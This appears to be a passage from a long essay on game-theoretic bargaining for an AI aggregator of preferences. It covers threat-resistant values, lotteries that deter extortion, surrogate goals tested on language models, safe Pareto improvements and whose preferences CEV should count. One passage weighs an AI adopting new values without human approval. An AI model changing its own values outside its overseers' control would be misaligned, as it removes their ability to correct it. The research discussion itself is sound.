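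The post suggests a fallback in which each side does what is best for itself, given what the other is doing. If Ann and Bob's talks fail, Ann has no reason to spend a unit on hurting him. The fallback is therefore zero for both, and they split the 10 units equally. Many games have several such fallbacks, though, and they may favour different sides. Commenters also objected that someone following functional decision theory might sincerely resolve to go straight in Chicken, so the threatening fallback may be what would really happen. When the two sides reach an agreement, we can't observe what would have happened if talks had failed.

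Ray and Vohra (2024) treat threats differently in bargaining among groups. They use what a group could get by breaking away as a constraint on the agreement, rather than subtracting it from the group's payoff before dividing the gains. If a group could get 4 units by leaving, for example, it must receive at least 4, but if the deal already gives it 5, its ability to leave earns it nothing extra. This approach suits groups that want to protect what they can achieve for themselves. A torturer achieves only a loss of 50 units by torturing, so such a constraint would not entitle the torturer to any payment.

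### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed a fuller replacement, called the ROSE value, which stands for "random-order surplus extraction". It begins by supposing that one player moves first and the other simply makes the reply that is best for itself. The first player can pay the second to choose the reply with the highest total instead, but has to make up for whatever the second gives up. The most the first player can keep is therefore

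$$\text{highest total} - \text{the second player's best payoff}.$$

The calculation is repeated with the roles reversed. Each player then gets half of the highest total, plus or minus half the difference between what each could extract.

If Ann moves first and works on the project, the highest total is 10 and Bob's best payoff is 5, so she can extract 5. If she also uses the device, the total falls to 3 and Bob's best payoff falls to −1, so she can extract only 4. The harm to Bob lowers both numbers by 6, so it doesn't change what Ann can extract, but using the device also lowers her own payoff by 1. Bob can also extract 5 when he goes first, so each of them gets 5.

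The two values differ greatly in the earlier cases:

| Who is making the demand | Cooperative-competitive value | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, who has the device | 7.5 | 5 |
| The owner of the lawn | 3 | 1 |
| A torturer who would lose 50 units | 499,975 | 0 |
| A torturer who would gain 100 units | 500,050 | 100 |

The ROSE value gives the sadist only what the torture would have been worth to the sadist, and it gives the lawn's owner only the 1 unit that she would have had by watering for her own sake. In effect, ROSE uses what a party would do anyway as its baseline, and it has weaknesses similar to that baseline's. One commenter describes a baker who has already made some bread and can either sell it or throw it away, so the ROSE value sets the price at about one cent. The commenter suggests that the baker should agree on a price before baking, but people can't always foresee what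 they will need. Someone could also still gain by posing as a sadist.

Diffractor makes strong assumptions: the players must know each other's payoffs and be able to pay one another, and the second mover must ignore any chance to influence the first by promising to retaliate. Diffractor proves that the value is the only reasonable one for a simple case in which one side can only pay, but has no equally satisfying proof for the general case. The protection also covers only harm that occurs whatever the target does. A player can still profit by inventing a move that ruins all the target's replies except surrender, though the profit depends on what surrender is worth to the threatener, not on how much the target would suffer. If both sides perfect such moves, the result approaches an even chance of each side getting its way, as in the random-dictator baseline.

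### Refusing by lottery

These values specify what the parties should agree on, but a target also needs a response to someone who demands more. Yudkowsky suggests complying at random, just rarely enough that the other party gains nothing on average by making the unfair demand.

The simplest case is the ultimatum game. Ann proposes how to divide 10 units, and if Bob rejects her proposal, both get nothing. Suppose Bob thinks an equal split is fair and Ann offers him 2, keeping 8. If he always accepts, she will always offer 2. If he always refuses, she has no reason to make low offers, but he gets nothing if she makes one anyway. Instead, he can accept with a probability slightly below $5/8$, or 62.5%. Ann then expects slightly less than 5, so she would have done better to offer an equal split. Bob still gets almost 1.25 units on average. If she offers him 1, he should accept less than 55.6%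 of the time.

To apply this to threats, let $w$ be what the demander gets if the target complies, $r$ what the demander gets if the target refuses, and $f$ what the demander would get from fair dealing. The demand doesn't pay as long as the target complies with a probability below

$$\frac{f-r}{w-r}.$$

In the torture case, fair dealing gives the torturer nothing, so $f$ is zero. We assume that the torturer always carries out a refused threat. For Chicken, suppose each driver loses 100 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves is worth 2 to each on average.

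| Demand | If target complies ($w$) | If target refuses ($r$) | Fair dealing ($f$) | Comply less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken: "I will not swerve" | 5 | −100 | 2 | 97.1% |
| An 8–2 split of 10 units | 8 | 0 | 5 | 62.5% |
| Torture that costs the torturer 50 | 600 | −50 | 0 | 7.7% |
| Torture that costs the torturer 6 | 600 | −6 | 0 | 1.0% |

In Chicken, the lottery is much better for the target than always refusing to swerve. Against an opponent who never swerves, a target who swerves 97% of the time loses about 4 units on average, while one who always refuses loses 100. Even though the target gives in so often, the opponent still does worse than by tossing a coin, because a crash would be terrible for the opponent too.

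The torturer who would lose only 6 units is much harder to deter. The aggregator can comply with less than 1% of these threats, so more than 99% would still end in torture, which is hardly better than refusing outright. The lottery is therefore weakest when torturers lose little by carrying out their threats, which is also when an aggregator that counts every mind is most exposed. Someone who withholds help can lose just as little. If a fair reward for saving the drowning child would leave the passer-by 100 units better off, but the passer-by demanded enough to be 1,000 units better off, the lottery would let the child drown over 90% of the time.

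The aggregator can give in more often when the demand is smaller. If the torturer who would lose 6 units by carrying out the torture stood to gain only 6 when the aggregator gave in, the aggregator could do so almost half the time and still deter the threat. A penalty would help more. If carrying out the torture brought a guaranteed penalty of 5,000 units, the aggregator could give in to the original demand up to 89% of the time, which would cut the risk of torture after each threat from 99% to about 11%. But no lottery can deter the sadist who would gain 100 units from the torture, because the sadist would be better off being refused than making no threat.

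The aggregator must also estimate the demander's payoffs. If it thinks the torturer would lose 50 units by carrying out the torture, but the true loss is 6, it might comply 7% of the time, and the torturer would gain about 36 units per threat. To be safe, it should base its lottery on the smallest plausible loss. If it knows nothing about the payoffs, it should refuse.

The other side has to understand the lottery as well. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky 2022) studies a claimant who takes some share of a resource and a responder who sees the claim only imperfectly before accepting or contesting it. The risk of conflict rises as the responder's view gets worse. In repeated dealings, the responder can deter greedy claims if both sides can see the evidence it acts on, but deterrence may be impossible if that evidence is private. An aggregator would therefore do well to publish its estimates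 and hold its lottery in public, though it would then have to explain to a victim's family that a random draw had gone against them.

### When the parties disagree about what is fair

Ann may honestly think that she deserves 6 of the 10 units because she worked harder, while Bob thinks they deserve 5 each. If both insist, they get nothing. With the lottery, Bob accepts her proposal slightly less than five times in six, so they lose the deal only about a sixth of the time. He isn't punishing her, and she has no reason to exaggerate what she thinks is fair, because a larger demand would bring her no more on average.

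This also helps when two people have different standards of fairness, as in the earlier example where Ann demanded 66.7 of 100 units and Bob's standard allowed her only 61.8. If Bob accepts her proposal just under 93% of the time, he still gives her no reason to prefer her standard to his, and they fail to agree only about 7% of the time instead of always.

The lottery has a similar advantage in disputes about the baseline. Under a rule that refuses threats and accepts offers, a small change in what the striking firefighters are thought to be owed can switch the response from always paying to never paying. With a lottery, a small change in the estimate of a fair wage changes the chance of agreement only slightly. But large disagreements are still wasteful. If Ann sincerely believes she deserves all 10 units, Bob gets nothing whether he accepts or refuses, and they lose the project at least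 half the time.

An aggregator has a further difficulty, because it has no fair share of its own to defend. An 8–2 split and an equal split both total 10 units, so an aggregator acting for Bob would have no reason to object to Ann's proposal, and rejecting it would reduce the total by 10 units. To use the lottery, the aggregator would have to adopt a standard of fairness that doesn't come from adding up units, and keep to it even when accepting an unfair demand would produce a higher total.

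## Can the harm from threats be reduced without changing who wins?

Even if an aggregator's lottery makes torture threats unprofitable, a committed torturer who makes one anyway will probably end up hurting a stranger. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann suggests making failed threats harmless without changing who wins. The agent adopts a surrogate goal of preventing some harmless event, and comes to care about this as much as preventing a real harm. A threatener can then threaten to cause the harmless event instead.

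In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but wants even more to stay alive, so Bob can threaten to kill her unless she pays. She changes her goals so that she also cares strongly that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across exists. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, she is still alive.

An aggregator could do the same with burnt money. Suppose it comes to treat a threatener burning 50 units of their own money as a loss of a million units, as long as the burning carries out a threat. Torture would also cost the threatener 50 units, so the two threats are equally believable. The aggregator responds the same way to both, paying if it thinks the threatener is more than 0.04% likely to go ahead.

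| What happens | Threatener | Others, if the threat was torture | Others, if the threat was burning money |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aggregator pays | +600 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| It refuses and the threatener goes ahead | −50 | −1,000,000 | 0 |
| It refuses and the threatener backs down | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The new goal helps only when a threat fails. An aggregator that always gives in loses 400 units per threat with or without the goal. If it refuses one committed threatener in ten, the goal cuts its average loss per threat from about 100,000 units to 365. An aggregator that refuses most threats gains even more.

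### Making the substitute work

The threatener has to believe that the aggregator really cares about the burnt money. Baumann considers whether an agent could pretend, but a threatener who saw through this would go back to threatening what the agent really cares about. An agent that has already adopted a surrogate goal also has a reason to hide it, because revealing it invites threats. It is easier to announce the goal before adopting it, or to build an AI with the goal from the start and let others inspect it.

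The threatener must also lose as much by carrying out the harmless threat as by carrying out torture. If burning money is worse for the threatener than torture, they will stick to torture. If they lose only 20 units by burning money, instead of the 50 they would lose by torturing, a threat is worth making whenever the chance of payment is above 3.2%, rather than 7.7%, so the aggregator should expect more threats. Penalties count too. If torture brings a guaranteed penalty of 5,000 units, the threatener has to lose 5,050 by carrying out the substitute, or people who would never have risked torture will start making threats. A surrogate goal that made threateners worse off could also backfire, since they might punish the agent for adopting it by attacking what it really cares about.

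It is hard to set the right substitute when only the threatener knows how many resources torture would take, a problem that Baumann (2019) models in *Surrogate goals and private information*. Suppose torture takes between 20 and 80 units, with every amount equally likely. If the substitute takes 50, half of the threateners will still prefer torture. The aggregator could deflect them all by accepting a substitute that takes 20, but it would then be easier to exploit.

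The new goal must not interfere with the agent's other goals when nobody is making threats. Alice's sphere meets this condition because it is so specific that it would hardly ever exist by accident. An agent could also care about the harmless event only when somebody causes it to carry out a threat, but the agent would then have to distinguish threats from offers. It helps if the event can vary in size, because a threatener who wants to apply more pressure can then threaten to burn more money instead of adding torture to the threat.

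Other people's goals also matter, because a threat to kill Alice puts pressure on her relatives too. If each of them adopts a different surrogate goal, threatening her life is the only way Bob can put pressure on the whole family at once.

Yudkowsky has objected that an agent with a surrogate goal would want to change its goals again. It could protect the sphere with a further surrogate goal, or delete the goal so that nobody could threaten it. Baumann replies that the agent could also care about keeping its new goals. An agent that chooses whole policies could instead respond to such threats because that is the best policy, without changing its goals.

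### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to a game that leave nobody worse off however the original game would have gone. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) illustrates the problem this avoids with a choice between having Alice and Bob play Chicken and giving them $5 each. The better option depends on how they would play Chicken, which may be impossible to predict.

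*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that want the same oil-rich desert. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. A country with an army can invade one without, so both commissions raise armies. If both also demand the desert, the countries go to war.

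The parliaments can't predict what their commissions will demand. But each parliament can publicly order its commission to raise no army and to treat a clash of demands as if it were war, perhaps by paying the commission accordingly. Each order applies only if the other parliament gives the same one. The table shows Aliceland's payoff first, then Bobbesia's.

| Who demands the desert | With armies | Without armies, as the commissions score it | Without armies, in reality |
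|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same demands, and the only real difference is that a clash no longer causes a war. In symbols, let $\Gamma$ be the original game, $\Gamma^s$ the new one, $\Pi$ the outcome that the representatives reach in a game, and $u$ the original players' payoffs. Then $\Gamma^s$ is a safe Pareto improvement on $\Gamma$ if it is certain that

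$$u(\Pi(\Gamma^s)) \geq u(\Pi(\Gamma)).$$

For example, if each commission demanded the desert a quarter of the time, the new orders would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the parliaments can agree to the orders without such an estimate.

The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that representatives never choose an option when another would be better whatever the other side does. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and in the scale of each player's payoffs. The second assumption is plausible if the commissions care only about their pay, but less so if they know that a clash is harmless and this makes them bolder.

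In its research agenda on these improvements, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London, also points out that showing a change is better than the default doesn't show that it is the best choice available. For example, if Aliceland can bind its commission, it could order the commission to demand the desert whatever Bobbesia does.

### Would each side agree?

Even if a change would leave nobody worse off, a player might reject it for fear of looking weak. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) study this problem in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, where players submit computer programs that can read each other. In their main example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their employers. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first employer and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the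 assistants disagree, there is no meeting and both employers get nothing. Each assistant may insist on its employer's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way.

A renegotiating program makes the same demand as before. But if the demands clash and the other program also renegotiates, both switch to a better outcome they both accept, such as slot 3. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player expects to do at least as well with such a program, provided the player is certain that nobody will punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

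The players might still disagree about which improvement to accept. The proposed solution is for each program to list the outcomes it would accept, which can depend on the other program's list. Under similar assumptions, this guarantees each player at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where no player could do better without another doing worse. In the meeting example, that is 1 each. No player ends up worse off than if it had given in completely, but the method can't guarantee anything better.

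In the torture case, the efficient outcomes are payment and no threat, so the guarantee would limit the aggregator's loss to 400 units and the threatener's loss to zero. Protecting the threatener in this way is dangerous, because the lottery relies on the threatener losing 50 units when its threat is refused. If it loses nothing, any chance of payment makes threats worthwhile. Burning money is wasteful, but it keeps this deterrent.

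The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that parties may demand more if they expect an improvement to make any conflict less harmful. One condition it considers is that each party must make the same demands it would have made if the other side had not taken part. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that letting programs read each other can also make aggressive commitments more credible.

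### Promises that others can check afterwards

When people make their own decisions, nobody can inspect their programs or verify that they have adopted new goals. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore studies promises that others can check by watching what happens.

In one example, two countries dispute a seaway, and each can send its navy or make a diplomatic announcement. If both make announcements, they share control, which is worth 2 to each. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both do, they fight and get −10 each. The countries agree to play a "token game" instead. They first decide what each combination of choices will lead to, then each writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper and they reveal the papers together. The agreement turns every payoff $v$ into $0.6v + 2$, so the incentives keep the same pattern and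 each country should write down what it would otherwise have done.

A country that is alone in writing "navy" still gets 5, but the other now gets 2 instead of 0. The extra value comes from using a lottery to decide which country claims the whole seaway, an option neither would normally choose. If both write "navy", the formula gives −4 each, which they could reach by tossing a coin between joint control and a real war. They have to risk a real war because writing "navy" would otherwise be too safe. (The paper prints −5.5 for the outcome where both write "navy", which doesn't fit its formula.)

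Computers can quickly check whether a game allows this kind of improvement. Promises not to use certain options are simpler, but deciding whether any such promise would help is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game. Improvements are most widely available when all players can prove what they would have done by default, because they can then agree to replace any inefficient outcome.

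### How often do such improvements exist?

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) extends token games by letting players promise to burn some of their own winnings, pay each other, or pay an outsider, depending on the outcome of the token game. The paper also tests several methods on 350,000 random two-player games with three to nine options per player. The table shows how often an improvement existed.

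| Method | Games with an improvement | Games where it could help only one player |
|---|---|---|
| Giving representatives new goals | 6.4% | 0% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Token game with money burning | 10.6% | 2.6% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 33.0% |

Payments make the biggest difference, but in most of the games where they allow an improvement, only one player can gain. The other player has no reason to refuse the improvement or to work for it. Random games may also be a poor guide to real disputes, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than the percentages.

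In almost every game, players can reduce the harm from threats without changing who wins by bringing in an outsider. Suppose two drivers in Chicken get −9 each if they crash, 5 and 1 if only one swerves, and 3 each if both do. They play a token game, but whatever its result, they choose a real outcome worth 6 in total and use payments to give each driver their payoff from the token game. If the token game ends in a crash, this leaves a surplus of 24 units. The drivers sell the right to this surplus to an outsider before they play. An outsider who thinks each driver has a one-in-six chance of not swerving would pay up to two-thirds of a unit, which the drivers share. In theory, this fails only if every outcome that might occur has the same total payoff and no other outcome has a higher one.

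These methods would reduce the harm from the torture threat less than a surrogate goal would. Suppose the threatener chooses whether to make a binding threat and everyone else chooses whether to pay. The outcomes with payment and with no threat are both efficient, and the paper's theorem implies that in such a case neither a plain token game nor money burning can help. If nothing is lost in transferring payments, an improvement is possible, but by the paper's formula it can reduce the others' losses by at most 40%. At that limit, paying would cost them 600 units instead of 1,000, and refusing would still lead to torture about 60% of the time.

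### Experiments with language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can respond to harmless threats the way they respond to real ones. The team used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them. In one, a fraudulent company demands that David, a restaurant owner, buy a listing in its online directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money.

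The team compared four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught the model to answer surrogate threats as it had answered ordinary ones.
- A three-step method had the model detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat and respond to the translation, each in a separate conversation.
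- A variant of the three-step method used a model fine-tuned to translate.

For each scenario, the team estimated how often the model gave in to the ordinary threat before the change and to the surrogate threat afterwards, then squared the difference. An average squared difference of 0.001 would mean a typical gap of about three percentage points. Fine-tuning gave the closest match, followed closely by the three-step method, while the simple prompt did much worse. The team fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, and that model refused to translate so often that the three-step method produced answers for just 55 of the 101 scenarios.

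The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 further scenarios, money might burn but nobody was making a threat, so a surrogate goal should have changed nothing. The three-step method changed the models' choices by 1% to 5%, depending on the model, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9%. The simple prompt changed them by just over 5% when the models reasoned in writing first, and by more than 10% when they didn't. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse at standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused to answer more often. The other methods had little or no effect on those tests.

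The team had to adjust the models' normal behaviour first, because some never gave in to threats and even strong models often gave in to pointless ones, such as a threat to waste money on something the target didn't care about. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may follow a simple prompt better. Most importantly, no threatener took part, so the experiments show that a target can treat the two kinds of threat almost alike, but not that a threatener would believe this and choose the harmless one.

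### What an aggregator would gain

A surrogate goal would spare strangers from torture when bargaining failed, and threateners would have less reason to create victims. But it leaves the threatener's 600 units in place. The forty minds that prefer plan B could threaten to burn money instead of torturing anyone, and the aggregator would still choose B. Baumann says the idea doesn't prevent losses from extortion or stop malicious agents from growing more powerful, and recommends combining it with other defences.

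Combining it with frequent refusal looks especially promising. If the aggregator used a lottery and complied with 7% of threats, threateners who carried out the other 93% would burn money. But the aggregator has to refuse real threats just as often, because threateners would return to torture if it refused only the harmless ones.

A sadist who would gain 100 units from torturing someone has no reason to burn money instead. Surrogate goals therefore don't protect against sincerely hostile preferences. They may also fail against a threatener who wants to influence the victim's family as well as the aggregator, since the family doesn't care about burnt money.

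Designers may need to decide about surrogate goals early. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, these goals may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes other bargaining commitments. A rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval could also prevent an AI from adopting them, for example if a war had left no humans to approve the change.

### Can it care about something that hurts nobody?

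An aggregator that counts only what minds want has no obvious reason to give burnt money any weight beyond the owner's loss. Its designers could create a mind that hates to see money burn, but on a preference view, burning money would then harm that mind. They could instead build the surrogate goal directly into the aggregator, but it would then sometimes give up things that real people want in order to prevent an event that bothers nobody.

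An aggregator without such an addition will refuse every surrogate threat if it judges each case separately, because paying would lose 400 units and refusing would lose only the 50 that the threatener burns. The threatener can foresee this and will threaten torture instead. For the substitute to work, the aggregator must stick to a policy that sometimes requires it to pay, even though paying is worse by its own count. It would need the same ability to stick to a policy in order to refuse real threats.

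The aggregator's everyday behaviour would also make it hard to believe that it has the new goal. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann notes that we learn what agents value largely by watching what they do, but a good surrogate goal should have no effect until somebody makes a threat. An aggregator that spends all day relieving suffering shows that it cares about suffering, but not that it cares about burnt money. It could show that it does by using some of its resources to prevent fires, but that would take those resources from people who need them.

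A machine whose workings others can read might avoid this problem. In the three-step method, the model that decides whether to give in receives only the translated threat, which doesn't reveal that the harm is fake. A threatener who could inspect such a system would not have to guess which harms affect its decisions. But the owners might later give in to public pressure and remove the translation step, just as they might abandon a policy of refusing threats.

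## Should a mind be counted only if it cooperates?

Lotteries and surrogate goals limit what a threatener can gain, or how much harm a failed threat does, but an aggregator that uses them still counts the threatener's preferences like everybody else's. Conditional inclusion, the main rival to counting every mind, would exclude the threatener. The usual condition is cooperation, so the aggregator counts a mind's preferences only if that mind would do its part in an arrangement that also benefits others.

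### Morality as a bargain

The philosopher David Gauthier gave a well-known defence of this idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He was a contractarian, someone who derives moral rules from what self-interested people would agree to. People who pursue only their own interests often end up worse off than if they had all held back, so each has a reason to accept limits on everyone's conduct. But nobody has such a reason to accept limits for the sake of someone who offers nothing in return.

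Gauthier recommended becoming a "constrained maximiser", someone who cooperates only with people who are likely to cooperate too. Suppose two people meet. Each gets 2 units if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, while a cheat who exploits a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the victim with nothing. Let $r$ be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, $p$ the chance that two of them recognise each other, and $q$ the chance that a cheat fools one of them. On average, they do better than cheats if

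$$\frac{p}{q} > 1 + \frac{1}{r}.$$

Constrained maximisers must recognise one another more than three times as often as cheats fool them if they make up half the population, and more than eleven times as often if they make up only a tenth. The condition therefore works only with a good test of who will cooperate. An aggregator that could read digital minds' programs might have a much better test than people have for one another.

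Gauthier also ruled out bargaining from threats. Under his rule, nobody may improve their position before the bargain by worsening someone else's, so a torturer's power to hurt a stranger gives the torturer no bargaining advantage. This baseline is fair, but it is hard to see why a purely self-interested torturer would accept it, so the rule looks more like a moral premise than a result of the bargain.

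### Cooperating with those who reason alike

Gauthier's cooperators need partners who can repay them. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld 2017) argues for extending cooperation to many who can't repay. It starts with a game in which twenty players, without communicating, each choose either to add $2 to every other player's winnings or to take $5 for themselves. Taking the $5 is better for a player whatever the others do. But if everyone takes it, each gets $5 instead of the $38 they would each get if everyone gave.

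Players who know that they reason alike may see their own choice as evidence of what the others will choose. Giving has the higher expected payoff if a player's decision to give is evidence that each of the other 19 is more likely to give, by more than about 13 percentage points. The writer Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality. When he tried a similar game on friends and colleagues, six cooperated and fourteen did not. Followers of causal decision theory would also decline to cooperate, because a player's choice has no effect on what the others choose.

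Oesterheld applies the argument to a universe so large that it probably contains many distant civilisations that think as we do. We can't affect them, but some of them may care about what happens here, and we may care about what happens there. If we promote their values when this takes little sacrifice, we have reason to expect them to do the same for ours.

This reasoning protects some of the weak. The leader of an advanced civilisation might discover a primitive one and be able to destroy it easily for its resources. The primitive civilisation could offer nothing in return for mercy. But the leader doesn't know whether a stronger civilisation is making the same decision about the leader's own, and sparing the weak is evidence that the strong will do likewise. Oesterheld therefore thinks it safe to exclude only agents who don't cooperate in this way at all, because every cooperator knows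 that this rule will not exclude them. Anyone who looks for a rule that excludes more agents in their own favour should expect others to do the same.

Cooperators don't all get the same weight, though. If a millionaire and a beggar pooled their resources and gave both sets of preferences equal weight, the millionaire would lose by joining. Oesterheld suggests choosing weights that give everybody the same gain from the compromise, perhaps adjusted for the resources each contributes. So even if power doesn't determine which minds are counted, it still affects how much weight they get.

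The condition also concerns how a mind reasons rather than what it wants. In one of Oesterheld's examples, twenty sadists play for hours in which to torture somebody. If they reason alike, they should cooperate, which results in more torture. A cooperation test would therefore count hostile preferences but exclude babies and chickens, which don't reason about such games.

It is also unclear how much the argument matters outside this cosmic setting. Oesterheld doubts it has many implications for dealings between people on Earth, where the ordinary effects of an action usually matter more. The idea is not currently one of the Center on Long-Term Risk's research priorities, according to the group's *Overview* of work on it.

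### Why coherent extrapolated volition counts living humans

Coherent extrapolated volition counts everyone now alive, including people who would never cooperate with anybody. But Yudkowsky's reasons for this choice, set out on Arbital, are partly contractarian. Living humans can support, tolerate or oppose an AI project, so a designer who wants to avoid a fight over who rules the world has to offer them something. "Everyone alive" is also an obvious stopping point, which people can agree on without long negotiations.

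Yudkowsky doesn't include the dead directly. The physicist Leo Szilard, for example, can't object to being left out, and if the living think it fair to include him, their extrapolated wishes can do so. Infants and tribes who have never heard of AI can't support or oppose the project either, but Yudkowsky includes them because they will live in the future that the AI shapes, their relatives might object to leaving them out, and ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring the dead. At least some of these reasons are moral rather than strategic.

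A commenter on the entry doubts that equal weight for every living human is an obvious choice. A rich person might prefer weights based on current influence, and a parent of many children might want to count future generations. Equal weights would also greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, whose opposition could do the project most harm. The commenter argues that if the aim is to prevent conflict, it would be more natural to give each party just enough influence that it has no reason to fight. This objection is strong because the need for support favours weights that follow power, so the case for equal weights has to rest on fairness and simplicity.

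Yudkowsky also worries that counting everyone could go badly wrong. Suppose that 90% of people, even after extrapolation, would happily let themselves own artificial people as slaves. The proposed safeguard has several steps:

1. The AI works out what everyone's extrapolated wishes call for.
2. It works out whether the project's contributors, weighted by their contributions, would accept this result on reflection. They can approve or reject it but not edit it.
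3. If they reject it, the AI repeats the extrapolation without any part of a person's decision-making that, given unchecked power, would neither consult others nor care about their welfare.
4. The contributors judge the new result, and the AI shuts down safely if they reject that too.

The fallback in the third step is meant to leave those it excludes with no grounds for complaint. Someone who thinks it acceptable to ignore others when one has the power can hardly object when others do the same. Like Harsanyi's exclusion of malice, the fallback can remove part of a person and keep the rest. It also tests what people would do with power, so behaving well while they are weak does not help them pass. The AI deletes any worries the extrapolated people have about the test, so that they can't adjust their wishes to pass it.

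This would probably exclude the fanatics who want a hell for everyone else, and also Ann, who would sacrifice the whole world for a single outcome. But it gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has. The test is also hard to apply to someone who would care for most people but persecute a minority, because the answer depends on how the AI divides that person into parts.

### The argument over animals

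In a 2025 online debate, one participant proposed that AI should be a positive force for all sentient beings, not just aligned with human values. Another replied that deciding whose wishes to extrapolate is a question of power, not of moral status. On this view, humans control what future AIs will care about, so they need to reach agreement with each other but not with chickens, and people who care about chickens can use their share of influence to protect them. Someone also asked whether an AI that gave half its weight to spiders, which seem to value a future full of prey trapped in webs, would be preferable to one that counted only humans.

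Others compared this to counting only Americans and hoping that they will care about foreigners. An AI that extrapolated only men's wishes might turn out well for women, but few people would want to rely on that. If anything, animals have more to fear, given how humans treat them on factory farms. *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient* describes how its writer felt reasonably confident a decade ago that extrapolated human values would include concern for every sentient being, though the title suggests that the writer has since lost that confidence.

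Another participant agreed that the question was about power, but argued that a small number of powerful people negotiating over the future would probably favour themselves, and knew of no bargain that had ever weighted everyone in the world equally. The reply was that one vote for each living human is simple enough to agree on, while arguments over anything more complicated could restart the race to build the AI first.

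According to a utilitarian critique of Yudkowsky's proposal, *CEV*, any such line is arbitrary. If we count living humans, why not animals, the dead, people who might have been born, or beings that want to maximise suffering? But beings that want to maximise suffering are a good reason to draw a line somewhere. The spiders are a good reason not to let animals steer the future, but they don't justify ignoring animals' pain.

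### Coalitions that fall apart

A contract based on cooperation also has to settle who cooperates with whom. Suppose three equal factions must divide one unit, and any two can impose a division. If they start with a third each, two can agree to take half each and leave the other with nothing. The excluded faction can then offer one of the winners 0.6 and keep 0.4. The faction that now has nothing can offer half to the one with 0.4, and the bargaining starts again.

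No division can end this. If two factions hold less than the whole unit between them, they can take all of it and both be better off. A division with shares $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ is therefore safe only if

$$x_1+x_2 \geq 1, \qquad x_1+x_3 \geq 1, \qquad x_2+x_3 \geq 1.$$

Adding these together gives $2(x_1+x_2+x_3) \geq 3$, so the shares would have to total at least 1.5 units, but there is only one unit to share. The core is game theorists' name for the set of outcomes that no group can overturn, and in this game it is empty.

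A stable coalition can also exclude a player who is willing to cooperate but has too little to offer. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* gives an example in which two players can get 5 units each by cooperating with each other. They could easily help a third player, who can do little for them. If all three cooperate and use the Nash bargaining solution, the pair get 4.33 each and the third player gets 5.67. The pair therefore do better without the third player, who is left with the 3 units it can produce alone.

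The outcome of 5, 5 and 3 is in the core. The paper proves that a stable outcome always exists if each player's benefit to the others doesn't depend on what anyone else does, and players outside a coalition make no threats. Majority voting doesn't meet the first condition, because a faction's vote is useful only when combined with another's.

### A majority that agrees about everything

Some coalitions have no reason to split. Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes a hypothetical majority, 51% of the population, who agree about everything. They would mildly prefer that a powerful AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. The AI follows the Condorcet criterion, a standard principle of voting theory that an option must win if it beats every other option in one-on-one votes. Hurting the minority wins every such vote by 51 to 49, so the AI does it.

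Cederborg explains that voting theorists could safely overlook this because they were thinking of elections for offices with limited powers. No elected government can suddenly start persecuting half the population without sacrifice or risk. A majority that barely cares will not risk a civil war, but a sufficiently powerful AI would remove that risk.

Suppose a proposal would give each member of a majority of 51 a gain of 0.01 units and each of the other 49 a loss of one unit. Adding up everyone's preferences rules it out, because the total would fall by 48.49. Counting everyone unconditionally protects the minority here. But if the majority can first have the 49 declared uncooperative, their losses are left out of the sum, and the total rises by 0.51.

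Requiring a larger majority would help somewhat. A two-thirds threshold stops a bloc of 51% but not a bloc of 67%. It doesn't make the division of a prize stable either, because the three-faction argument works for any number of equal factions and any threshold short of unanimity. Unanimity makes every division stable, but only by giving everybody a veto. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* discusses the difference between steering humanity into a narrow range of futures and steering it away from one, and an aggregator could set a separate threshold for each. If a third of people could block any future they dreaded, the 49% would be safe.

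Rights reduce what a coalition can take. If each of the three factions is guaranteed 0.3 units, they can fight over only the remaining 0.1. Some pair can still overturn any division, but the loser keeps 0.3 instead of getting nothing. In Cederborg's case, a right not to be tortured would rule out torture, provided the majority couldn't vote to abolish the right.

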